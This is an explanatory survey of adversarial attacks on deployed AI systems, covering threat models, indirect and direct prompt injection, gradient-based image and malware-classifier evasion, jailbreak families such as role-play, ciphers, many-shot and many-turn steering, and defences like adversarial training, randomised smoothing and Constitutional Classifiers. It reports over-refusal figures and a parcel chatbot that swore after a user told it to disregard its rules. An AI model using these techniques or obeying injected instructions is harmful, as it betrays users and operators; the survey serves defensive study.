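# Adversarial attacks on deployed AI systems and the security of human-AI interaction

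## Deployed AI systems, their inputs and their attackers

An adversarial attack on an AI system is an attempt to make it misbehave by giving it an input made for that purpose. The input may be an altered photograph, a carefully worded prompt, a web page with hidden instructions, or a document planted where the system will later look. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password or a flaw in the server software. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted between 2021 and July 2024. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes their work, a taxonomy of attacks, to give security engineers and machine-learning researchers a common vocabulary, since they often use different words for the same thing.

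People rarely use an AI model on its own. They use a deployed system, which combines the model with instructions, data sources, tools, filters and an interface. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the company's rules for model behaviour, lists memory, monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers around the model in its products. Some deployed systems are agents, which act through tools as well as answering. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools.

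### One request to a mail assistant

The mail assistant is a hypothetical product, an agent that reads a user's inbox, searches the user's documents and can send mail. Its user, Ruth, types a request for it to find her landlord's latest message about the lease, compare it with the contract she signed, and reply if the figures differ.

The assistant's software starts the model's input text with the standing instructions of the operator, the company that built the product on someone else's model. (Anthropic uses the same word for businesses that build on its programming interface.) The software then adds Ruth's request. The model cannot open an inbox itself, so it produces a tool call, a request that other software carry out an action or fetch data. The software runs the search, adds the messages it finds to the text, and calls the model again. A second tool call fetches the contract, and a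 third sends the reply, perhaps after a filter checks it or Ruth clicks a button to allow it. The model then writes a short answer, which the interface shows to Ruth.

Different people can write to each of these inputs. Only the operator writes the standing instructions. Ruth writes the request, though she may paste in text from elsewhere. Anyone who knows her address can write to her inbox. The document store holds her own files and anything other people have shared with her. Strangers also contributed to the model itself, because its developer trained it partly on text they put on the web. Ruth reads the answer but may never open the messages that shaped it.

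### Commands and data in one sequence

The model receives the operator's rules, Ruth's request, the landlord's mail, the contract and its own earlier output as one continuous text, called the context window. Software cuts this text into tokens, pieces of a few characters each, and the model uses the tokens so far to compute which one is likely to come next.

Developers wrap each stretch of text in tags that identify its source, such as system, user or tool, and train the model to rank the sources. OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command. Every instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher-level instruction when two conflict. OpenAI describes this ranking as a target that its production models do not yet fully meet.

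Models can misidentify the source of text even when it is correctly tagged. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activations whose text it is processing. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in each of five tags, so that only the tag differed. They then put text that sounds like a user inside the tag for tool output. In one model, the probe gave a probability of about 88% to "user" and 9% to "tool". Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least role confusion to 70% where they found the most. Probes need access to a model's internals, so the direct measurements come from open-weight models, and applying the findings to closed commercial models requires inference.

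Older technologies had a similar fault, which engineers fixed by separating commands from data. The telephone network once carried its control tones on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right note could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a new standard in the 1980s moved control signals to a separate channel, after which whistling no longer worked. Databases had a comparable problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers now send the command and the values separately, so the database never treats a value as a command.

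Sources disagree on whether the same kind of fix can work for language models. Vassilev and colleagues liken the models' weakness to the flaw behind SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls that comparison dangerous. The SQL fix works because database engines already handle commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token and has no such distinction to enforce. On this view, prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and designers should concentrate on limiting the damage. Vassilev and colleagues also say that current defences give no full protection and suggest that designers assume some injections will succeed, but David C gives a reason to doubt that a fix like the one for SQL injection will be found.

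An image classifier is a far simpler target. It takes one picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". It has no standing instructions to override and no retrieved text that could pass for a command. An attacker can alter the picture or tamper with the model's training pictures. The immediate result is a wrong label, but a car that acts on that label may do harm.

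A language model without memory or tools is still fairly close to this, because it has one input and one output, and a filter can check both (Chu, 2026, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*). Agents are different because harm can arise from a combination of permitted actions. The mail assistant is allowed to search Ruth's documents and to send mail, and together these permissions are enough to deliver her contract to a stranger.

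### What an attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Nobody can say whether the mail assistant is secure without a threat model, because someone who can only send Ruth a message poses a different problem from an employee of the AI model's developer.

Vassilev and colleagues divide attackers' goals into four categories. The first three are the usual concerns of computer security, and the fourth applies to generative systems.

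- **Availability.** The attacker stops other people from getting timely use of the system. A message in Ruth's inbox might send the assistant into a long and pointless task, or lead it to treat its own search tool as forbidden.
- **Integrity.** The system does its job wrongly, in the way the attacker wants. A classifier mislabels a sign; a summary of the landlord's letter leaves out the rent increase.
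- **Privacy.** The attacker obtains restricted information. It may be Ruth's mail, the operator's instructions, personal data from the training set, or facts about the model's design. (Security engineers usually call this goal confidentiality.)
- **Misuse.** The attacker gets round restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its output, such as a refusal to help with weapons.

One attack can serve several goals. If hidden text makes the mail assistant forward Ruth's contract, the assistant has followed the attacker's instructions, which is an integrity failure, and the contract has leaked.

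Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including the model's architecture, its training data and, for a generative model, its weights (the numbers that training sets). Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study the case because a defence that withstands it should also withstand weaker attackers. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and uses the same interface as any customer. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Attackers can often make up for missing knowledge more easily than it seems, since a person who has never seen Ruth's assistant can often open an account with the same product and practise there.

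Then there is what the attacker can touch. For generative systems the taxonomy lists four capabilities:

- Query access is the ability to send prompts, which any account holder has.
- Resource control is the ability to change something the system will read while in use, such as a web page, a shared file or an inbox.
- Training data control means getting examples into the data from which the model learns.
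- Model control means changing the model's weights, which openly released models permit and some commercial fine-tuning services partly permit.

For classifiers and other predictive systems, the list is slightly different and includes control of the test input, the training labels and the source code. A stranger who emails Ruth has resource control over a single message, which is the only capability an indirect prompt injection needs.

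Attacks also differ in how long they persist, which older classifications mostly left out. Chu separates attacks that work within one call to the model from those that last for a session, those that carry over between sessions through the agent's memory, and those that remain in the training data or weights until something triggers them. Chu's survey of 116 papers found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. One person did all the classification, so the survey's exact counts are uncertain, but the gap is plausible because a test that has to run for weeks is hard to build.

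The main classes of attack, arranged by these questions, look like this:

| Attack | Who writes the hostile input | When it acts | Who usually bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example: an altered input that a model misclassifies | Anyone who can alter the image, sound or file | At the moment of classification | Whoever relies on the label |
| Jailbreak: a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse | The user | During the conversation | Third parties whom the output helps to hurt; the developer |
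| Direct prompt injection: user text that overrides the operator's instructions | The user | During the conversation | The operator |
| Indirect prompt injection: instructions in content that the system reads | A third party | When the system reads the content, perhaps long after the attacker wrote it | The user, in many cases |
| Poisoning of training data | A third party who publishes or contributes data | After training, sometimes only when a trigger phrase appears | Anyone who uses the model |
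| Poisoning of a document store or memory | A third party, or an agent already under an attacker's influence | In a later request or session | Later users of the store |
| Data extraction: prompts that draw out training data, stored documents or the operator's instructions | The user | During the conversation | People whose data the system holds; the operator |

This table lists the user as both attacker and victim, and what a defence can achieve depends on which role the user has. A warning on the screen may help Ruth when a stranger's message has misled her assistant, but it does nothing against a user who is trying to break the operator's rules.

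### Attacks, errors and misuse

Suppose the mail assistant sends Ruth's contract to the wrong person. If the model confused two contacts with similar names, that is an ordinary error, a kind of inaccuracy that Vassilev and colleagues leave out of their taxonomy. If a message in the inbox contained an instruction to send the file, that is an attack. The screen may look the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a record of what the model read and which tool calls it made. Better accuracy on ordinary mail fixes the confusion between names, but it is not enough against an attacker, who looks for whichever inputs still fail.

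Definitions of security risk in AI agents differ in scope. NIST's 2026 request counts three kinds: attacks with hostile data, backdoors deliberately planted in a model, and models that nobody has tampered with but that still endanger confidentiality, integrity or availability. The third kind covers a model that pursues a goal its developers did not intend, or that follows the literal wording of a task but defeats its purpose. This wider definition makes sense for a security team that has to contain the damage, but it is too wide for a study of attackers because the third kind involves no attacker.

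An account holder can also misuse a system without attacking it. If Ruth asks the assistant to write a fraudulent invoice and it complies at once, she has misused a system that worked as built. Chu excludes such misuse, and NIST's request also excludes the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. But if the assistant refuses and Ruth then writes a prompt to defeat the refusal, she is attacking the system, and her prompt is a jailbreak. The distinction between misuse and attack therefore depends partly on which restrictions the owner chose to impose. Breaking into the operator's servers belongs to conventional computer security, even if the intruder steals a model.

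### Attack success rate

The usual measure of how well an attack works, or how badly a system resists it, is the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks that a judge rules successful:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another model. In every case, its verdict is an imperfect proxy for whether the system did what it should not.

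The attack success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose testers write 40 messages, each with a hidden instruction to forward Ruth's contract, and run the mail assistant five times on each. The assistant forwards the contract in 10 of the 200 runs, each time in response to a different message. If each run is an attempt, the rate is 5%. If each message is an attempt, and succeeds when at least one of its five runs does, the rate is 25%. A tester could defend either figure, since the first describes an attacker who has one chance and the second an attacker who can try again. Readers cannot compare two rates without knowing how attempts were counted for each.

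For this reason Chouldechova and colleagues tie the rate to a threat model with three parts: the criterion for success, the range of goals from which the testers draw their attacks, and the conditions under which the attacker works, such as knowledge and resources. The measured rate then estimates an underlying probability, as a survival rate in a clinical trial estimates the rate for a wider population of patients. Their scheme also allows for an "attack" that leaves the original prompt unaltered. The test of the mail assistant needs an equivalent control, the same 200 runs with the hidden instruction removed, because the assistant may sometimes send a contract to the wrong person without being attacked, and those mistakes would otherwise be counted as successful attacks.

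## Small input changes that cause wrong classifications

An attacker who wants a wrong label from an image classifier has to work on the numbers that make up the picture. A digital photograph is a long list x of brightness values. During training, a program adjusts the model to reduce its loss L, a number that is low when the model gives the correct label y with confidence and high when it does not. The attacker wants the reverse, and looks for a change d that makes the loss as large as possible while no pixel moves by more than a small amount e:

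maximise L(x + d, y), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ e for every pixel i

The limit e is meant to keep the change too small for a person to notice. Researchers often set it to 8/255, which lets each pixel change by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps between black and white. Some studies instead limit the overall length of the change or the number of values the attacker may alter.

### From one gradient step to many

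Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large neural network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss with a straight-line approximation around the original picture. Let gᵢ be the gradient at pixel i, meaning the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. For small changes,

L(x + d, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ

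Each term involves only one pixel, so the attacker can deal with the pixels separately. Where gᵢ is positive, the best move is to brighten the pixel by the full e, and where it is negative, to darken it by e. The result is the fast gradient sign method:

d = e × sign(g)

Computing the change takes one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses. On handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 caused a simple classifier to mislabel 99.9% of the images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. On a much larger network, changing a photograph's pixel values by the smallest step an 8-bit image can record was enough to alter the label.

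The straight-line approximation gets worse as the picture moves away from x. The iterated form of the attack therefore takes smaller steps of size a and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + a × sign(gₜ))

Here "clip" moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than e to the nearest permitted value. Researchers call the whole method projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From these experiments they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that rarer points with higher losses might exist.

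### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results, and that every pixel is changed by 0.01. If an attacker moves each pixel in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, for a total drop of 1.0. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically shifts by only √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth as much. An image whose score is 0.5 above the threshold therefore keeps its label under random noise but loses it under the attack, even though each pixel changes by the same amount in both cases.

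The ratio between the two totals is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with image resolution. A tester can therefore infer almost nothing about a model's resistance to attack from its tolerance of camera noise. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this by training a network on randomly altered digits, and it still misclassified at least 86% of adversarial digits. Training on adversarial digits cut the error rate on them from 89.4% to 17.9%.

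They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost like this linear classifier, but that claim has not held up as well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided the input space of networks into the regions in which each network is exactly linear. The original picture and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction did. The arithmetic is correct for a linear model, and the attack works on deep networks, but why it works on them is less settled than the example suggests.

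### Attacks without the weights, and attacks on objects

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights. An attacker who can only query the model can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly, submitting it again and observing how the score changes. Hiding the scores doesn't prevent this kind of attack. The documentation of Dreadnode, which supplies attack software for security testers, covers several methods that need only the final label. These methods require many queries, which a provider can count and limit.

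The other route, called transfer, is to train a substitute model on similar data, use its weights to craft an altered input that fools it, and submit that input to the real target. This works because models with different designs and training sets often make the same mistake on the same altered input. An input that fools several substitutes is more likely to fool the target too.

Physical attacks change what a camera photographs, because an attacker standing by a road, for example, cannot set the pixels in a passing car's camera. The attacker drops the limit e and instead confines the change to one area, such as a sticker on a sign or the frame of a pair of glasses. Within that area, the change can be as large as the attacker likes. The pattern must keep working as distance, angle and light change, so attackers usually optimise it over many views. Vassilev and colleagues list the well-known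 demonstrations: stop signs misclassified as speed limit signs, cars made to swerve into the opposite lane, and glasses that caused a face recognition system to misidentify the people wearing them.

### Traffic signs in four production cars

Most of those demonstrations used research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested attacks on commercially sold cars. They borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 cars from best-selling brands in the United States and drove them at 5 mph past signs on a rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons. They tried to make the cars miss a stop sign or a 25 mph sign, using three published attacks that had already transferred between AI models in the physical world. They generated each attack's pattern on two substitute models. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised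 speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign. They ran each combination three times.

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, which both involved the stop sign in the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer. Each combination was run three times, so the 0% and 100% rates are rough, but that doesn't explain such a large gap.

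Wang and colleagues suspect that a feature they call spatial memorisation helps cars resist these attacks. They showed each of four parked cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove on. Three of the cars still reacted when they passed the place where the sign had stood. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must therefore prevent detection throughout the approach, while one who wants the car to detect a false sign needs to succeed only once. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results on this basis, the success rates of some attacks fell from 50% to 90% as reported to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the one car that failed had it.

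### Malware in Gmail attachments

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) report a more successful attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. Gmail runs its most thorough scanners on only some attachments. A small neural network called Magika first classifies the file's type from 1,536 of its bytes and routes it to a scanner for that type. If Magika misclassifies a malicious document, the document goes to a scanner built for another file type. Google had published Magika with the same weights that Gmail was using, so the team had white-box access to part of a commercial security system.

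Researchers searched for bytes they could alter without breaking a file, and used gradients to choose among them. Across seven common formats, changing 13 bytes fooled Magika, Gmail's routing network, in 90% of cases. That rate applies to Magika alone. As a proof of concept against the whole pipeline, the researchers sent an altered malicious PDF to their own account with Gmail's permission, and it got past Gmail's other checks and was delivered.

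Keeping the production weights secret gave limited protection. When the team attacked a copy of Magika retrained from a different random start, examples made on a single substitute model succeeded 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes, compared with 90% under white-box access. Training more substitutes closed most of that gap. The team's chosen defence scrambles the input with a secret key before the network reads it, using one round of a standard cipher, which adds less than a microsecond per file. A well-resourced attacker then had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google put this defence into production, but it offers little protection against someone who obtains the weights and the key, or who can make a very large number of queries.

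This case also shows that the limit e means little outside image research. Nobody looks at the bytes of an attachment, so an attacker who needs 50 changes instead of 13 can make them. Nasr and colleagues count bytes to make defences comparable, and they acknowledge that the count is a poor measure of an attacker's effort.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The most widely studied defence trains the model on attacks against itself. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as two nested problems, where θ stands for the model's weights:

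minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over permitted d of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

The training program handles the inner problem, which is the attacker's, by running PGD on each picture in a batch. It then handles the defender's outer problem by updating the weights so that the model labels the altered pictures correctly, and repeats both steps with fresh attacks on the updated model.

A low worst-case loss on a picture guarantees that no permitted change can make the model mislabel it. But the bad change PGD finds may not be the worst one, so a low measured loss is evidence of safety but doesn't prove it. The guarantee also covers only permitted changes. A model trained against changes of 8/255 isn't guaranteed to resist a change of 16/255 or a sticker.

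Researchers report a model's robust accuracy, the share of test pictures it still labels correctly under attack. Weak attacks inflate this figure, and early figures were often far too high. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and circumvented seven. Many of the defences stopped attackers from using the model's gradients to find pictures it would mislabel, but those pictures still existed. Researchers then adopted AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. AutoAttack's designers re-tested more than 50 defended models and found that the reported robust accuracy of most was more than 10 percentage points too high, according to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing.

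Progress since then has been slow. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy in 2017 against their strongest attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 74% under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 186 models on the public RobustBench ranking in July 2026, and the best CIFAR-10 result at e = 8/255 was 75.28%. That model still got about a quarter of the pictures wrong under invisible changes, which is far from what a security engineer would call secure. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the best result was 62.12%, at half that e. The newest model on the ranking dated from 2024, so unlisted work may have done better.

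Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Bunzel compared adversarially trained image models with normally trained ones of the same architecture and found average losses of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the test. In the Gmail study, training against 10-byte changes lowered the file classifier's accuracy from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes took it below 90%. Attacks larger than those used in training still succeeded almost every time. The team dropped the method because even a small loss of accuracy affects millions of users. Adversarial training also requires more computation, because every training step includes a multi-step attack, and Mądry and colleagues found that robust models need to be much larger.

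Perfect robust accuracy is not a sensible target either. The 2024 scaling study predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, however much computing is used. Its small test with human viewers suggested that human accuracy levels off at about the same point, because some changes within the 8/255 limit alter the picture so visibly that the original label no longer fits.

### Randomised smoothing and its certified radius

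Randomised smoothing lets a defender prove a bound on an attack's effect without finding the worst attack. The defender makes many noisy copies of an image by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most frequent label. If an attacker changes the image by a distance much smaller than σ, the new distribution of noisy copies overlaps heavily with the original one. The share of copies that receive the winning label can therefore fall only by a limited amount, regardless of how the classifier works.

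*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) states the condition, which Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. If the winning label has a probability above one half, no change within a certain radius can displace it, and a larger margin gives a larger radius. In its usual form, with p as a lower bound on that probability,

certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The radius measures straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, it is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The aligned attack on 10,000 pixels from the linear example has a length of √10,000 × 0.01 = 1.0, so the certificate covers it. If p is only 0.90, the radius shrinks to 0.64 and the certificate no longer does. A sticker that changes 100 pixels by 0.5 each has a length of 5, far outside either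 radius.

The certificate guarantees only that the label will stay the same, so a wrong label can also be certified. The guarantee is also statistical, because the defender estimates p from a sample. *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a rival method with absolute guarantees, puts the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1% and considers even that too high where security is critical. It also reports that each certificate requires running the model thousands to tens of thousands of times per image, which seems impractical in a moving car. Noise makes ordinary pictures harder to classify too. Recent versions use an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification, but *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still describes the method as limited to small attacks and says it reduces accuracy.

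### What real attackers do

All of this work assumes an attacker who uses optimisation to find the input changes. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked whether such attackers exist outside laboratories. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found no case that stemmed from gradient calculations. They also studied data from a security company's deployed detector of phishing websites, which had given uncertain results for about 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. When the team examined a small part of the rest, they found tricks that fraudsters had used for decades.

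In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Facebook's spam detection has several layers that mix machine learning with ordinary rules, and the early layers exist partly to stop attackers who probe at scale. An attacker has to get past the whole system, often without learning promptly what it decided. Researchers rarely model these obstacles. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at the top four security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort.

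Later writers have mostly agreed. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) makes the same criticism of research on isolated models, and adds that real attackers don't need to keep their changes invisible. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to systems that monitor network traffic for intruders. Outsiders can't query these systems or see their gradients, so the practical threat, according to the paper, is likely to be simple changes made blindly.

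This evidence is not conclusive, as Apruzzese and colleagues themselves acknowledged: "We cannot prove it (yet)." The phishing sample contained pages about which the detector was uncertain, whereas gradient attacks often produce wrong answers with high confidence, as the digit experiments showed. A phishing page that the detector confidently misclassified would have passed without review and never entered the sample. An incident database also misses attacks that nobody noticed.

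The Gmail test is the best evidence against their view, though it is consistent with their premise that attackers choose the easiest method that works, which is usually guesswork or an old trick. Once a company publishes the weights of a component that its security depends on, a gradient attack may become the easiest method. Defenders can therefore ask which of a particular system's models an outsider could copy or download, and what a wrong answer from each of those models would let through.

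### Altered images aimed at models that read text

The same mathematics applies to language models that accept images. Such a model converts an image into a series of vectors and places them in the context window alongside the text. An attacker who has the weights can compute a gradient through every step from the pixels to the output words. The attacker picks a piece of text for the model to produce, then searches for a small change d to the image that makes that text as likely as possible. The target can be any text, including a tool call, whereas an attack on a classifier can only target one of its labels.

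Suppose a stranger sends Ruth a message with an altered company logo that looks normal to her, and her mail assistant processes the image. Unlike readable instructions placed in an image, the alteration contains no words, so a filter that searches for suspicious wording won't detect it. *Auto-ART* cites research that found systematic weaknesses to such changes in agents of this kind, both in how they connect words to parts of an image and in how they use tools.

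The stranger would still face the difficulties that caused most of the attacks on cars to fail. The weights of leading commercial models are secret, so the stranger would have to design the logo using an open model, and it would have to work on the commercial model too, even after the assistant's software resized and compressed it. The stranger could instead write a plain instruction in the body of the message, which requires no gradients or substitute model.

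## User prompts that override a model's rules

Users are easy to overlook as attackers, but anyone with an account can write a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's trained refusals, without access to the model's gradients or weights. Developers defend against jailbreaks by training the model to refuse and by adding filters that scan the conversation.

### How developers train refusals, and why they fail

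A developer first trains a language model to predict text from a vast, mixed collection, then turns it into an assistant with a second, much smaller round of training. In this second round, the developer shows the model sample requests with good answers, then scores the model's own answers, rewarding useful replies to ordinary requests and refusals of forbidden ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the biology training data for GPT-5.6, a family of models released in July 2026, included examples based on threat scenarios and extra examples of the kinds of requests that earlier models had refused too rarely or too often. Because refusing is a learned tendency rather than a rule enforced by code, other learned tendencies can outweigh it.

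*Jailbroken* (2023) proposed two explanations for these failures, and researchers still use both. One is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for following instructions and penalises it for refusing harmless ones, so a prompt can set helpfulness against safety. In one type of attack, the user asks the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. The model complies because the instruction looks harmless, and a refusal is then unlikely to follow the phrase.

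The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. General training covers far more languages, formats and subjects than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form that its safety training never covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) suggests that attacks a model resists one at a time may succeed in combination, because the mixture is unlike anything in its safety training. Both explanations remain hypotheses, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers still poorly understand why particular jailbreaks work.

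OpenAI's tests on biology prompts show the trade-off between refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. GPT-5.4 refused about 30% of the harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to about 4% of the most dangerous ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the newer family, refused about 1% of the harmless requests but gave unsafe answers to nearly 6% of the most dangerous ones. A developer can always make a model refuse more, but it will then also refuse more ordinary questions from students and researchers.

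### Families of jailbreak

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 jailbreak techniques for *AI Security Leaderboard*, a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI. They adapted most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums. Attackers usually combine several techniques.

In role-play and persuasion, the user changes the apparent situation by asking the model to speak as a character, claiming some authority, or presenting the request as research. These framings exploit the model's training to be helpful and to go along with a story. Many contain no forbidden request and only make another technique more likely to work. When FAR.AI's experts composed 500 combinations from the collection, 385 were universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests without new wording for each. In this test, it had to succeed on more than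 75% of the requests in at least one of five fields (four kinds of weapon, plus cyberattacks). The figure is for combinations, so it doesn't isolate the effect of role-play.

Other attackers disguise the request with a cipher, odd spelling, a translation or a picture of text. This exploits mismatched generalisation, but the disguise can also make the model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used hard science questions to test two attacks that break up and disguise text. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly in plain text, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The difference between the attacks matters to defenders because a better disguise might preserve more of the model's ability.

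An attacker can fill a long context window with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with forbidden requests, then add the real request at the end. Language models pick up patterns from their context, so these examples can lead the model to comply as well. In Anthropic's 2024 experiments, the attack failed with five invented exchanges but worked consistently with 256.

Many-turn steering begins with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden subject in small steps. Each message seems to follow naturally from the model's last answer, so a filter that checks each message separately may miss the attack. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft's version, called Crescendo, could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

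In an automated search, a program tries a prompt, observes the result and revises the prompt. The program can use gradients, as in the attacks on images, if it has access to the model's weights; otherwise it has to rely on the model's replies. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With the safeguards switched off, a model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards and the figure fell to 0%, though only for that particular attack.

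### Users who override an operator's instructions

Users can also use these techniques to try to override the rules a company sets for its chatbot, an attack called direct prompt injection. In January 2024 a customer of the parcel company DPD told the company's support chatbot to disregard its rules. The chatbot swore at him and criticised the company, and he posted the exchange online. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the service.

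DPD temporarily lost a support tool and was publicly embarrassed. An operator may also have put private material, such as pricing rules, in the chatbot's standing instructions, and a user can obtain it by persuading the chatbot to repeat those instructions.

An operator's rules often have less protection than the developer's. Developers train models on many examples of forbidden weapons requests, but an operator's rule may be a single sentence that the model has never seen before. The model has to follow that rule because it comes from the operator, and models rank sources imperfectly. The developer's filters may not help either. OpenAI's real-time monitors for GPT-5.6 screen for dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and are not designed to flag a parcel company's chatbot for swearing.

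Suppose the mail assistant's operator forbids bulk mailings in its standing instructions. Ruth's prompts might get the model to break that rule, but they could not change a fixed limit on recipients in the mail-sending software.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added two trained classifiers around a model as filters. One screens the user's prompt, and the other screens the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway through. The developer writes a "constitution" that describes permitted and forbidden content, and language models generate the classifiers' training examples from it. To cover a new danger, the developer revises the constitution and generates new examples.

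Anthropic tested the first version for thousands of hours. It reported that 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. The filters increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues say the added computation and refusals limited the first version's use. They also found attacks that worked because neither filter saw the whole exchange.

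Their successor reads the answer together with the prompt, in two stages. The first stage is a probe, which is extremely cheap because it reuses the activations the model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word doesn't trigger it. If the score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a second classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The system then combines the two:

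final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by paying testers to seek answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a serious weakness whenever testers used a single attack to get answers to more than five of the questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

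| Design | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost, with the first design as 100 | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then larger filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
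| Probe, then probe and filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

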